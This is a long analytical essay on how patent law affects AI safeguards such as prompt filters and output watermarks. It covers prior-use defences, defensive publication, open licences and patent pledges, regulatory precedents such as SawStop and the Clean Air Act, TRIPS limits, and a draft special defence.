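A patent owner doesn't have to allege copying, but has good reason to. The allegation makes infringement look deliberate, which can increase the damages, and a jury may find theft more compelling than an accident. The researchers counted any allegation, however vague, that the defendant had drawn on the patent or the owner's product. They found such allegations in 21 complaints, or 10.9 percent of those they studied. Thirteen of the 21 were against makers of generic drugs, who have to match the original drug's active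 ingredient.

| Industry | Complaints | Alleged copying | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceuticals | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| Chemistry | 25 | 14 | 56% |
| Mechanics | 38 | 3 | 8% |
| Electronics | 31 | 2 | 6% |
| Software | 67 | 2 | 3% |
| Semiconductors | 11 | 0 | 0% |

Some complaints fall under more than one industry. The software figure comes from a small sample, but even the upper end of its margin of error is only about 7 percent.

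Cotropia and Lemley also examined 1,871 cases in which trial courts issued opinions between January 2006 and February 2008. Judges or juries found copying in 33 of them, or 1.8 percent, and 22 of those concerned generic drugs.

These figures don't prove that the other defendants invented independently. A patent owner may not know how a competitor developed its product. Judges seldom need to mention copying, because it doesn't affect liability, and the most obvious copyists may settle before a judge writes an opinion.

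To see whether complaints omitted allegations of copying, the researchers looked at 102 cases in which a written opinion discussed copying. The complaint had alleged it in 94 percent of them. So owners who argue copying usually do so from the start, but this check doesn't cover copying that owners never discovered.

Other data suggest more copying. Cotropia and Lemley report proven copying in 17 percent of cases where a court found wilful infringement. They cite older data in which James Bessen and Michael Meurer put the share at 44 percent.

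There are also many possibilities between copying and independent invention. For example, an engineer may pick up part of an idea at a conference from somebody who has used the patented product. Cotropia and Lemley conclude that the overwhelming majority of defendants developed their products independently, but their data support only the weaker claim that patent owners rarely accuse software companies of copying.

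The study also can't show how likely an independent inventor is to be sued, because it leaves out everyone who never heard from a patent owner. Lemley's four American rulings on prior use don't show this either. In the study, Cotropia and Lemley do estimate the effect of a general defence. If the law punished only copying, they estimate, about 90 percent of patent suits would disappear.

### Do the arguments fit AI safeguards?

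None of these researchers studied AI safeguards, so applying their work to the field is a matter of inference.

Many safeguards seem to come from several developers at about the same time. Vermont mentions Amazon's patent on one-click buying, a technically trivial invention that had no use until online shopping took off. Prompt filters are similar, because many businesses began to need them at about the same time. StruQ and OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, which take a similar approach, appeared in the same year.

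The argument that a patent gives its owner too large a reward is weaker for Preamble because Preamble filed so early. Two safeguards can also overlap without both developers having invented everything in a patent claim.

The cost of rediscovery varies more. Two teams that each spend a month building a similar classifier easily meet Maurer and Scotchmer's condition. A company that spends two years discovering a new kind of attack may not meet it, because most of its expense went into finding the problem. Once the attack is public, a rival avoids that expense and might devise the same defence in a week without seeing the company's design.

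One of Vermont's objections to the model doesn't apply to hidden filters, because a competitor can use a chatbot without learning how its filter works. But if the filter's owner applies for a patent, the published application will normally reveal the method.

Safeguards also protect people who never buy them. A filter that stops an assistant from leaking its user's emails protects everyone who wrote to that user. Suppose each unit of screening prevents 50 cents of harm to outsiders. In the licensing example, sales rose by 10 million units, so outsiders would gain $5 million on top of the $4.5 million net gain to buyers and sellers. But if the defence meant that nobody developed the filter, outsiders would lose the $25 million of protection they would have had under a monopoly.

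These benefits therefore increase both the good and the harm the defence could do. If the first inventor also spent $9 million, the defence does more good than harm in this example as long as its chance of preventing the invention is below about 14 percent. Counting the benefit to outsiders raises that threshold only to about 15 percent. It matters more whether developers would build the safeguard anyway, and many would, because they need it to protect their own products.

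The models fit small security companies less well. In Shapiro's model, two inventors share the market equally, but a start-up with a patented filter may face a cloud company that independently invented the same filter and gives it away with its other services. The start-up could then earn almost nothing, and investors who expected this might not fund it, especially if the patent was its main advantage. But small companies also need protection from other people's patents, and they can least afford to check for them.

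Vermont leans towards letting an independent inventor pass the defence on to only one party, so that the patent owner doesn't suddenly face dozens of competitors. This limit would cause problems for free software. A volunteer who invented a filter independently could go on using it, but the thousands of people who downloaded the code and ran it themselves might still infringe.

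## Publication, patent pledges and shared licences

Publishing a safeguard can protect more people than a prior-use right does. If the publication defeats a later patent, both a volunteer who gives away a filter and everyone who downloads the code are safe from that patent. A developer facing an existing patent can seek a licence or a promise from the owner not to sue, but most such promises come only from companies that chose to make them.

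### Publishing before somebody else files

Defensive publication means describing an invention in public so that nobody can patent it later. The description must be published before a rival's filing date.

A publication can defeat a patent claim on its own only if it describes every feature of the claim, combined in the same way. It must also give enough detail for a competent engineer to build the invention without excessive experimentation. If a feature is missing, a court may still find the claim obvious in light of other prior art.

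A developer doesn't need to have built or tested what it describes, so it can include versions it has no plans to use. If the firm with the chatbot publishes only its one-classifier filter, a rival might still patent a filter with two. The firm could add that the filter may use several classifiers, each trained on a different type of attack, that these classifiers may run on a separate system from the model, and that the response may depend on the type of attack. A paragraph like that, with enough detail and published before HiddenLayer's filing date, would have been a serious obstacle to claim 1 of its patent on prompt classifiers.

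People must also be able to find the text. American courts ask whether an interested person could have located it with reasonable diligence. A dated paper on a public preprint server should meet this test, but a web page that no search engine indexes might not.

Publishing now offers no protection against patents with earlier filing dates, such as Preamble's. It may make a lawsuit more likely, because the patent owner can compare the firm's description with the patent's claims. It makes sense to search for existing patents before publishing.

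The firm also gives up its own chance of a patent, immediately in Europe and after a year in the United States. If it wants to block others but needs more time, it can file an American patent application, let the patent office publish it, and then abandon it. The application then counts against later American patents from its filing date.

### How much to tell attackers

Attackers can also read defensive publications. Someone who knows how a filter works can build a copy and practise on it, and a prompt that gets past the copy may also get past the original. But the publication only has to teach an engineer to build a working filter, not the firm's exact one, so the firm can leave out much of what would most help an attacker.

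| Detail of the filter | Can the firm withhold it? | Effect on later patents |
|---|---|---|
| The steps, their order and where they run | No | These are the features a later claim is likely to list |
| How to train the classifiers | Not entirely | Without a workable method, the text may not count against the claim on its own |
| The trained weights | Yes | An engineer can train new ones |
| The exact score at which it blocks a prompt | Usually | A patent on a narrow range of scores might survive, so it helps to publish a broad range and explain how to choose |
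| The list of suspicious phrases | Yes, unless the list is the invention | The general method still counts |

The published text doesn't have to name the product that uses the method, and some disclosure databases accept anonymous entries. If the text describes six versions of a filter, an attacker can't tell from it which one the firm runs.

That doesn't help if the secret detail is the invention. Suppose a filter recognises a hacking tool by the odd way it spaces words. If the firm publishes this detail, the tool's author will change the spacing. If the firm leaves it out, the publication won't stop a rival from patenting the trick. The firm could wait until the tool is obsolete and risk the rival filing first, or file a patent application itself and keep the trick secret a little longer. Otherwise it has to rely on records of its own prior use.

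Publishing the general design of most filters seems worth the risk, since attackers can already learn a lot about them by testing prompts.

### The patent clause in Apache 2.0

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is a free toolkit for checking what users send to a language model and what the model answers. NVIDIA releases it under the Apache License 2.0, which Sinclair's *Licence Profile* describes as a widely used open-source licence with an express patent grant.

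Each contributor gives every user a free, worldwide and perpetual patent licence, under a clause quoted in *How to make sense of the Apache 2 patent license*. The contributors include NVIDIA and any outsider whose code becomes part of the toolkit. The licence covers only patent claims that the contributor has the right to license and that its contribution necessarily infringes, alone or in combination with the program it was submitted to.

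Suppose NVIDIA had a patent on using two classifiers for two types of attack. If NVIDIA's code in the toolkit included both classifiers, users would have a licence to the patent. If it included only one and a firm wrote the other, the firm's combination could infringe a claim that NVIDIA's contribution didn't infringe, and the Apache licence wouldn't cover it.

A user who sues anyone, claiming that the program infringes a patent, loses the patent licences for the program. A counterclaim has the same effect, as the copy of the clause in *License Texts* shows. For example, a rival might sue the firm, and the firm might respond that the rival's copy of NeMo Guardrails infringes one of the firm's own patents. The firm would keep its copyright licence and could still run the code, but NVIDIA and the other contributors could then enforce their patents against the firm. A suit over an unrelated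 product wouldn't end the patent licences.

OpenMDW is a newer licence written for AI models. According to LexBlog, a user who sues over patents in the model materials loses all rights under the licence, but a user who was sued first can respond without losing those rights.

Neither licence covers patents that belong to people who never contributed. If HiddenLayer hasn't contributed to NeMo Guardrails, it has granted the toolkit's users nothing, and NVIDIA can't license HiddenLayer's patents to them. *For Approval*, a message in the Open Source Initiative's review of OpenMDW, likewise states that a provider can grant only rights that it holds or can pass on. A firm that downloads a free safeguard therefore still needs to check other companies' patents.

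### What C2PA members promise

The promise made by C2PA's members covers a specification rather than a particular program. Anyone can implement the specification without joining C2PA or paying a licence fee, according to its *FAQs*.

The legal commitment is in version 5.0.1 of C2PA's membership agreement, which uses a form from the Joint Development Foundation. Companies that join a C2PA working group must license their "essential claims" on terms taken from the World Wide Web Consortium, the web standards body. C2PA's own code is licensed under Apache 2.0.

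Under the W3C (2004) policy, a claim is essential only if nobody can implement the required parts of the standard without infringing it. If a member patents a faster way to calculate hashes but the ordinary way still works, the claim isn't essential and the member can charge others to use the faster way.

The free licence must be open to everyone in the world, including non-members. The patent owner can require users to license their own essential claims in return. It can also suspend the licence of a user that sues it over such claims.

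A C2PA member can exclude a patent by giving written notice before C2PA approves a specification. C2PA publishes these notices, and an implementer should read them. A member that leaves remains bound by its existing commitments, including those for material that was in a draft 45 days before it left. The agreement also binds later owners of a patent, and a member that sells one must include the commitment in the contract of sale.

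None of this binds an outsider such as KeeeX. The World Wide Web Consortium has a procedure for such cases, in which an advisory group can recommend designing around an outsider's patent or withdrawing the standard. C2PA's patent terms use the consortium's licensing rules but not this procedure. Even with the procedure, C2PA might not have learned of KeeeX's patent in time, because the consortium's policy doesn't require members to search for patents.

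### OpenAI's pledge

OpenAI's *Our approach to patents* (2025) is two short paragraphs long. OpenAI promises to use its patents "only defensively", but the promise stops protecting anyone who:

- threatens or brings a claim against OpenAI;
- starts a proceeding against it;
- helps somebody else do either;
- engages in "activities that harm us or our users".

These exceptions reach well beyond patent disputes. A copyright suit counts as a claim, so if a newspaper brought one against OpenAI, OpenAI could then enforce a patent against the newspaper's own prompt filter. The last exception is even vaguer, and OpenAI might say that a researcher who publishes a way around its safeguards has harmed its users, even if the researcher's aim was to get the weakness fixed. In *OpenAI's patent licensing "promise" is not what it seems* (2024), the patent law firm MBHB also objects to the breadth of the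 exceptions. The law professor Crouch (2024) thinks the pledge may be more of a public-relations move than a meaningful commitment.

It is also unclear whether a court would enforce OpenAI's patent pledge. Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Discusses OpenAI’s Recent Patent Pledge* reports Ghosh's view that the pledge may have no legal backing. A company that relied on the pledge could argue that OpenAI had misled it and should not be allowed to sue it. That argument would be stronger if the company had saved a dated copy of the pledge and recorded at the time that it was relying on it.

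The English High Court was the first court to analyse a patent pledge, according to the law article *OpenAI's patent pledge*. The case was a dispute between the vaccine makers Moderna, Pfizer and BioNTech. Moderna had promised in 2020 not to enforce its Covid-related patents during the pandemic, but narrowed the promise in March 2022. The court held that the original promise didn't protect Pfizer and BioNTech after that date. The present wording of OpenAI's pledge may therefore not protect a developer for the life of a patent.

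OpenAI's pledge also doesn't mention later owners. If OpenAI sold a patent, the buyer could argue that it had promised nothing.

Google's Open Patent Non-Assertion Pledge, from 2013, requires buyers of the pledged patents to honour it, but it covers only patents that Google lists, and only their use in open-source software. Microsoft's Open Specification Promise, from 2006, covers patents needed to implement listed specifications. Neither pledge covers AI safeguards in general.

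### The Shared AI License Foundation

Anthropic and Microsoft made a more binding commitment in April 2026, when they joined Genentech, IBM and Meta in launching the Shared AI License Foundation (2026), or SAIL. Its members license certain AI patents to each other. Membership costs $25,000 a year, though early-stage companies may get a discount, according to Mondaq's *Beyond Defensive IP*.

Each SAIL member gets a free, worldwide licence to the other members' patents for use in AI foundation models, such as large language models, and in the software and services that support them. Members also forgive each other's past infringement if the licence would now allow it, according to Mondaq's *SAIL Membership Agreement Explained*. Scherer's *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership* (2026) reports that the licence excludes hardware, user applications, user interfaces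 and versions of a model built for a particular field.

Whether the licence covers a safeguard therefore depends on where the safeguard is used. A filter that Anthropic runs in front of all its models looks like supporting software, while one that a bank builds into its own customer-service chatbot looks more like part of a user application. The licence could cover the same code in one place but not the other.

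According to Legal 500's *Beyond Defensive IP* (2026), what patent owners give up by joining depends partly on how they write their claims and group their applications. A member could try to keep a filter patent out of the licence by limiting its claims to user applications.

SAIL binds later owners of a member's patents, and those patents stay licensed to the other members after the member leaves. The licence it receives in return generally ends when it leaves, unless it has paid for at least three years. Its licence can also be suspended if it sues another member over the covered technology or challenges the validity of that member's licensed patents. A member that wants to challenge a weak filter patent at the patent office may therefore have to choose between the challenge and its licence, unless the patent's owner sued first.

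SAIL's 11 members in November 2026 didn't include HiddenLayer, Preamble or OpenAI, so joining would give a developer no rights to those companies' patents. Google and Nvidia weren't members in April.

The number of patents in SAIL is also easy to overestimate, because the 33,000-plus patent families that the foundation's announcement says members have filed or acquired since 2019 cover all kinds of technology. Scherer cites an estimate that only about 4.3 percent of IBM's patents and 3 percent of Microsoft's would qualify. For Anthropic the share is 41 percent, but its portfolio is much smaller.

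### Patents that change hands: LOT Network

A company may never sue over its patents but later sell them to a firm that does. LOT Network, a non-profit with more than 5,700 member companies, exists to reduce this risk. It says 87 percent of the patents that firms that mainly sue over patents have used in American lawsuits came from operating companies.

Under LOT Network's *LOT Agreement* (2018), members license their patents to each other in advance, but the licence takes effect only when a patent reaches an "assertion entity". This usually means a company that, together with its affiliates, got more than half its revenue over the past year from enforcing patents. A company below that threshold also counts if its managers have approved a plan to pass it.

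The agreement also treats each infringement complaint a company files as $100,000 of income from enforcement, so a shell company with no revenue can become an assertion entity by filing its first lawsuit.

The licence covers all kinds of technology, including AI safeguards, although it doesn't name them. It waives claims for earlier infringement, protects the customers of licensed members, and binds every later owner of the patent. A member can leave with six months' notice, but its existing patents remain subject to the agreement.

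This is useful protection for a small developer worried about a lawsuit many years from now. But it doesn't stop one member from suing another, so a security vendor could join LOT Network and still enforce its filter patent against a competitor. It also doesn't cover patents that no member has ever owned. LOT Network says it covers 39.8 percent of American patents in security technology.

### Open-source packages: the Open Invention Network

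The Open Invention Network, founded in 2005, restricts patent lawsuits between competitors, but only over listed open-source software. Its members agree not to enforce their patents against this software, called the "Linux System", which now includes much more than the Linux operating system. Open Invention Network (2026) counts more than 4,000 members with over three million patents.

A safeguard is covered only if its package is on the list. Open Invention Network's *Linux System Definition Branding* (2026) also requires the source code to be generally available under an open-source licence or in the public domain. A firm's secret prompt filter is therefore not covered, even if it runs on a Linux server.

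In June 2024 the Open Invention Network (OIN) expanded its list of protected packages but left out AI (ZDNet, *OIN expands Linux patent protection yet again (but not to AI)*, 2024). In January 2026 it added more than 650 packages, including some for security. A developer who uses NeMo Guardrails or another free filter should check whether the list names that package.

Fewer patent owners may have agreed to license their patents for the newly listed packages. Under Open Invention Network's *OIN 2.0 License Agreement*, companies that joined before 27 January 2026 stay on the old list until they sign the new contract. Just over 100 organisations had committed to the new contract at launch, including Google, Microsoft and Meta. For a package that appears only on the new list, a developer should check whether the patent owner it is worried about has signed. Small businesses and individuals can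 still join for free.

### Do these agreements prevent lawsuits?

LOT Network's *How we protect members* says that members avert thousands of potential lawsuits. The best support for this is the network's own count in LOT Network (2024). More than 260,000 active patents and applications had left the network, and more than 4,100 of these (about 1.6 percent) had gone to firms that don't make products.

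The figure of 4,100 doesn't measure how many lawsuits were avoided. That number could be lower, since most patents never reach a court and a buyer that can't sue members may sue somebody else instead, or higher, since a single patent can lead to dozens of lawsuits. A fair test would follow companies before and after they joined and compare them with similar companies that stayed out, which LOT Network's count doesn't do.

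The Open Invention Network says it has shielded open-source developers from patent aggression, but its announcement includes no comparison with unprotected software. SAIL is less than a year old. The claim that all three reduce lawsuits is supported only by the organisations' own statements, although the licences do give members a defence they can use in court.

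## Should prior-use protection be widened for safeguards?

Nobody appears to have published a proposal for a patent defence specifically for AI safeguards. The closest ideas address other problems. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) calls on AI companies to promise legal protection to researchers who test their systems in good faith. Merritt (2023) proposes compulsory licences for patents on AI-made inventions. Two online essays, *How to Troll for Good* and *Patent Trolling to Save the World*, discuss using patents to restrain AI developers, which is nearly the reverse of protecting safeguards from patents.

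Lawmakers have dealt with patents on other protective technology, and those precedents suggest how a defence for safeguards might work or fail.

### Three kinds of reform

Congress could improve the prior-use defence for every technology, write a special one for safeguards, or limit how owners can enforce patents against safeguards, no matter who came first. If a rival applied for a patent on a prompt filter on 1 June 2024 and three firms built the same filter independently, the choice of reform would determine which of the three were protected.

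| Firm's first use in the United States | Present defence | Better general defence | Special defence for safeguards | Relief whoever came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes, with more room for upgrades | Yes |
| December 2023 | No, six months too late | Yes | Yes, with more room for upgrades | Yes |
| January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |

A better general defence would mainly move the cut-off for prior use to the filing date, as Lemley proposes and most other countries already do. Nobody would have to define a safeguard, and American judges could learn from decades of German and British rulings.

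A special defence for safeguards makes sense only if they need something that other inventions don't. The best candidate is the freedom to upgrade, because filters go out of date faster than most industrial processes.

Relief for everyone would help the most developers but also cost patent owners the most. It could be complete immunity or a licence at a price set by a court. Most of the precedents give relief to everyone.

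### Surgeons

In 1992 the surgeon Samuel Pallin obtained a patent on a way of cutting the eye in cataract surgery so that the wound closed without stitches. He later sued another surgeon, Jack Singer, over a similar cut. A 1996 court order ended the case and declared the disputed claims invalid, but the suit had alarmed doctors, and Congress changed the law that September.

Under section 287(c) of the patent statute, a doctor who performs a patented procedure infringes the patent, but the owner can't collect damages or legal fees from the doctor or the hospital, or get an injunction against them. The immunity doesn't cover using patented machines or drugs, and it doesn't protect companies that sell them.

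Copying this rule unchanged would do little to protect safeguards. HiddenLayer's patent also claims its method as a computer system, which is a machine. If the immunity excluded machines, the owner could still sue over the same filter under the system claim.

An immunity that also covered machines would be much harsher on patent holders than the medical immunity is. Surgeons earn their living by operating, and most would keep devising better techniques without patents. A start-up may earn all its income from a prompt filter, and under such an immunity its customers could build the same filter without paying.

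### Pollution controls

The Clean Air Act offers a milder model, in which the patent owner gets paid. Under the U.S. Code's *Mandatory licensing* (2018), a federal court may order a patent owner to license a pollution control on reasonable terms if:

- a company needs it to meet certain emission standards, such as those for new vehicles or hazardous pollutants;
- it isn't otherwise reasonably available;
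- there is no reasonable alternative;
- the lack of access may substantially reduce competition or tend to create a monopoly.

The head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has to apply to the Attorney General, who then has to certify that the conditions are met. The company can't ask the court itself.

Congress passed this provision in 1970, but no court has had the chance to use it. *Public Patent Powers* (Dolbow, 2025), a survey of 68 American laws that let officials control how patents are used, reports that the EPA and the Justice Department have never requested a licence. Perhaps they never needed to, because a rule that forces an industry to buy a device gives its inventor a reason to sell. But the history of one rule suggests that the power sometimes went unused when it could have helped. In 1992, when deciding how to limit fumes from dry cleaners, the EPA treated a control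 device as "unachievable" for some existing machines because it was patented. *Compulsory Patent Licenses and Environmental Protection*, a 1993 law-journal comment, argues that the agency could have sought a licence instead.

Critics had feared that the provision would discourage research on pollution control. The comment cites a 1982 survey by the American Bar Association, in which about 16 percent of the companies that knew of the provision considered it when deciding whether to invest in an idea. That share is noticeable given that nobody had used the power, but the figure doesn't show how many companies dropped a project.

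A similar power for safeguards would need a different trigger. Emission standards are legal duties, but most developers install prompt filters voluntarily, so they could not show that the law required the patented method. Developers would also need the right to apply directly to the court, because a licence that depends on two government officials may never be granted.

Courts can sometimes reach a similar result without a special statute. In 1934 a federal appeals court found that Milwaukee's sewage plant infringed a patent on treating sewage, but refused to shut the plant down because the city would otherwise have had to pour raw sewage into Lake Michigan. Judge Morgan used similar reasoning when he refused Centripetal an injunction against Cisco in 2020.

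### SawStop's table saws

SawStop makes table saws that stop the blade almost instantly when it touches a hand. In 2003 the people behind the company asked the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to require such technology on all table saws. The agency spent more than twenty years on the question, and patents were one of the main points of dispute.

In 2017, CPSC proposed a rule that required a result rather than a particular method. When a test probe standing in for a finger approached the spinning blade at one metre per second, the cut could be no deeper than 3.5 millimetres. The revised proposal, *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), estimated that the rule would prevent or reduce about 49,000 injuries a year, with a net benefit of between $1.28 billion and $2.32 billion a year.

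Manufacturers could in theory meet the limit in their own way, and Bosch had built a rival safety saw. But in January 2017 the International Trade Commission barred Bosch from importing and selling it because it infringed two SawStop patents. Dolbow found only three cases in which the commission had refused to block a product on public-interest grounds, all involving goods that buyers couldn't get elsewhere, whereas SawStop's saws were already on sale.

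According to CPSC's *Minutes of Commission Meeting* (2023), Commissioner Peter Feldman voted against publishing the revised proposal because SawStop held more than 100 related patents and the agency didn't know whether other companies could get licences. Commissioner Richard Trumka replied that the estimate of $2.32 billion already assumed that companies would struggle to get licences or have to invent something new. He suspected that manufacturers were really afraid of lawsuits over their older, more dangerous saws.

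The agency also had to work out what licences would cost. In *Advocacy Comments on CPSC’s Proposed Safety Standard for Table Saws* (2024), the SBA Office of Advocacy, the federal office that speaks for small businesses, asked the agency to publish all the information it had about these costs. That would have been hard to do, because SawStop had little reason to name a price. ToolGuyd's *Companies Allege SawStop Refused to License Safety Tech* quotes a 2011 letter to a competitor in which SawStop's founder, Stephen Gass, explained that royalties would bring in less than selling its own saws. Gass said SawStop would license every manufacturer if the agency made the technology compulsory.

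In February 2024 SawStop promised to dedicate one patent to the public on the day a proposed safety rule took effect, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *SawStop to Dedicate Patent to Public Amid Proposed Safety Rule* (2024). That May it sued the saw maker Felder over three other patents. *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* (2024) pointed out that agency staff had named Felder's technology as a possible alternative to SawStop's.

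The agency withdrew the proposal in September 2025. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) says only that the agency no longer intends to issue a final rule, so it doesn't show that the patents caused the withdrawal.

A rule that requires a result instead of a method can still leave competitors unable to comply without infringing a patent. The Power Tool Institute's *Facts About CPSC’s Proposed Table Saw Rule*, from a trade group that opposed the rule, argues that some of the patents on table saw safety devices cover any device that reacts quickly enough. If a law required filters to block 99 percent of a standard set of attacks, a patent claiming that result could cause the same problem. However, Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices* reports that Altendorf and Felder found other ways to protect users' hands, although SawStop disputes Felder's right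 to use the one it found.

No prior-use defence would have protected Bosch's saw, because SawStop had invented the technology years earlier. The dispute is therefore a better guide to what happens when a regulator wants everyone to adopt one company's invention than to what happens when several developers create the same filter at about the same time. Software is also easier to redesign than a saw, at least until other products depend on it.

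### When the law requires a safeguard

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act already requires one kind of safeguard. Companies that provide AI systems for generating text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that a machine can detect that it is artificial. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that year gave companies until 2 December to comply for systems already on the market. A company that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

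Article 50 requires the marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, taking costs into account, but it doesn't prescribe a method. A voluntary code of practice is more detailed. Its March 2026 draft called for providers to combine digitally signed metadata, of the kind C2PA uses, with an invisible watermark.

Suppose somebody has a valid European patent on a watermark that survives cropping. A provider can use a different watermark if one works nearly as well. If none does, the provider could buy a licence, use a weaker mark, or infringe the patent and risk an injunction.

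A provider that chose the weaker mark might argue that the patented one was too expensive, since Article 50 takes costs into account. If the owner refused to license it at any price, the argument would be less certain, because a patent is a legal obstacle and the article refers to what is *technically* feasible. The voluntary code doesn't resolve this, because it can't give anyone permission to use a patented mark.

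The prior-use defence would help few providers here. Most added marking because the law required it, probably long after the patent owner had filed. Those that started early would still have to prove their right separately in each country.

A compulsory licence would suit this situation better, and some European countries already have a general procedure for granting one. A German court can grant a licence if the applicant has tried to get one on reasonable terms and the public interest requires it. In 2017 Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld such a licence for an HIV drug because some patients needed that particular drug. A provider could argue that the public needs reliable marking, but would probably lose if another watermark met that need. A German licence also wouldn't cover France or Italy.

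China's approach leaves less room to avoid a patent. Since September 2025, China has required labels in the metadata of AI-generated files, and a mandatory national standard sets the format. Chinese rules say that mandatory standards should in principle not involve patents, so officials at least have to look for relevant patents before they impose the duty. The European Commission could similarly ask everyone who helps write a marking standard to disclose and license their patents, although patent holders outside that process, such as KeeeX, could still sue.

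### What trade law allows

TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property, limits how far any country can widen prior-use protection. Article 30 allows exceptions to patent rights if they are "limited", don't unreasonably conflict with the normal exploitation of the patent, and don't unreasonably prejudice the owner's legitimate interests. Countries must also take account of other people's legitimate interests. Article 27 forbids discrimination between fields of technology.

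The main ruling on these articles is *Canada – Pharmaceutical Patents*, from 2000. The European Communities challenged two Canadian patent exceptions for makers of generic drugs. One let them make a patented drug before the patent expired to get regulatory approval, and the WTO panel accepted it. The other let them manufacture and stockpile the drug during the patent's last six months, and the panel rejected it because it set no limit on how much they could produce.

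An ordinary prior-use defence should pass this test. It helps only people who started before the filing date, and the owner keeps its rights against everyone else. A 1990 negotiating draft of TRIPS listed prior use as an example of a permitted exception, and dozens of WTO members have such a defence.

A special defence for AI safeguards also has to satisfy Article 27. The panel in the Canadian case held that the article's ban on discrimination applies to exceptions too, but that countries may make genuine exceptions for problems that arise only in certain product areas. The United States would have to show that safeguards have such a problem. It could argue that safeguards need constant upgrades, but virus scanners need them too. A defence that covered computer security in general would therefore be easier to justify than one limited to AI.

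From 1999 to 2011 the American prior-use defence covered only business methods, and no WTO member brought a case against it. That doesn't make the defence lawful, but it suggests that a narrow prior-use right is unlikely to start a trade dispute.

Complete immunity for safeguards would probably violate TRIPS. Someone who patents a filter normally earns money by selling or licensing it to people who need filters, and the immunity would protect those same people. Section 287(c) is safer because it covers surgical methods, which TRIPS expressly lets countries exclude from patenting, while TRIPS has no such rule for software. Countries can also refuse patents to protect public order or morality, but only if they need to prevent the invention's commercial use, and the purpose of the immunity is to get safeguards into use.

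A compulsory licence can comply with Article 31, but the authorities must consider each case on its merits, the applicant must normally have tried to get a licence on reasonable commercial terms, and the owner must receive adequate payment. A law that let anyone use any safeguard patent for a fixed fee wouldn't meet the first condition. If a country grants the licence because the owner isn't using the invention, there is also a waiting period, during which a prompt filter could become obsolete. The treaty text that Struver quotes sets this period at three years from the grant of the patent or four from the application, whichever ends later.

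The WTO can't easily enforce any of this at the moment. Its appeals body stopped working in 2019, so a country that loses a case can leave it unresolved by appealing. Congress would still have reason to stay within the treaty, because American companies rely on it when other countries weaken their patents.

### Draft terms for a special defence

If Congress did want a special defence, it could start from section 273 of the U.S. Code and change these terms:

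| Point | Section 273 now | Possible rule for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Commercial processes and the things used in them | Features that filter, monitor, restrict or mark what a computer system takes in, does or produces, in order to prevent harm or misuse |
| Cut-off | One year before the filing date or the inventor's earlier disclosure | The filing date or the inventor's earlier disclosure |
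| Preparations | Don't count | Count if the design was complete and the firm had decided to launch it |
| Secret use | Counts | Counts |
| Proof | Clear and convincing evidence | More likely than not, if the firm deposited dated records with an independent body |
| Upgrades | Covered unless they infringe additional claims | Also covered if they infringe additional claims, for a royalty |
| Sale of the business | Buyer may use it only at existing sites | Buyer may move it to other data centres, but not add it to its other products |
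| University patents | Usually no defence | Same defence as against other patents |

The definition depends on what the accused feature does, so it would cover a classifier that blocks malicious prompts but not a limit on free users' prompts meant to sell subscriptions, even though the limit also restricts an AI system. If a classifier both blocked attacks and chose advertisements, the defence would protect only the blocking.

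Judges shouldn't have to decide whether a safeguard is good for society. A program that monitors how employees use a chatbot might prevent leaks and also invade their privacy. *Ordre public exceptions for algorithmic surveillance patents* (2024) opposes excluding most surveillance inventions from patenting, partly because the patent system is poorly equipped to judge the effects of using them. Courts would have the same difficulty with a defence that depended on a safeguard's benefits.

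The cut-off keeps the part of the present rule that takes account of the inventor's public disclosure as well as the filing date. Suppose an inventor describes a filter in a blog post in January 2024 and applies for a patent in June. If only the June date counted, a reader could build the filter in February and claim to be an earlier user, and the patent owner might be unable to prove the copying.

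Congress couldn't move the cut-off much later. Under the Paris Convention, an older treaty that TRIPS incorporates, an inventor who files in one country has a year to file in others, and nobody can gain prior-use rights from what they do between the two filings. A defence for everyone who started before the patent application became public would break that rule.

The royalty for upgrades is the largest departure from present law. For example, a firm might have had one classifier before the filing date and added a second in 2025, which brought its filter within another claim of the patent. The firm would keep the original filter for free and pay a royalty for the addition. At the 3.5 percent rate that SRI received from Cisco, a vendor that sells $2 million of filters a year would pay $70,000. To stay within Article 31, a court would set the actual rate in each case, after the firm had asked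 the owner for a licence.

This rule would remove the legal incentive to leave a known weakness unfixed. It would also let an early user take an improvement straight from the patent, which German law forbids. The royalty makes that fairer to the owner, but the owner could no longer refuse permission.

A wider exception is harder to design for free software. If a volunteer with a prior-use right puts the code online after the filing date, thousands of people might run it, and an exception covering them all would no longer be limited in the way TRIPS requires. One compromise would cover people who run the volunteer's own releases but not companies that build the code into products for sale, though a WTO panel might still find that too broad.

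These terms would not help firms that started using a safeguard after the filing date. For them, Congress could add a compulsory licence modelled on the one in the Clean Air Act, available only when the law requires the safeguard and no reasonable alternative exists. Firms should be able to apply for it themselves.

### Objections and replies

Companies might relabel ordinary products as safeguards. A social network could say, for example, that its system for ranking posts "filters harmful content". This would be a serious problem for an immunity, because the label alone could protect the network from patent claims. It matters less for a prior-use defence, since the network would still have to prove that it was using the same method before the filing date. The label would mainly help it get the easier terms on upgrades, and the courts could refuse those terms where preventing harm wasn't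 the feature's purpose.

The defence could also hurt safety start-ups. If a large cloud company had privately used a filter in one product before a start-up patented it, the company could offer the filter to millions of customers, because the defence doesn't limit volume. A cap on volume would prevent this but leave new customers unprotected. The draft gives the start-up some income from upgrades and keeps its patent in force against everyone who started later, but that may not reassure its investors. This risk to start-ups seems the strongest reason to prefer a better general defence, which would leave the start-up more control over upgrades.

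Others worry that inventors would keep more secrets if the defence were widened. Lemley doubts it, because a patent is usually much stronger than a trade secret, and a small change to one defence is unlikely to alter a company's choice between them. He also thinks the computer industry learns little from patents, since they are vague and the technology moves quickly. Some secrecy about safeguards is useful anyway. But developers learn from each other's published defences, and a firm that could safely keep using its own filter would have one less reason to publish.

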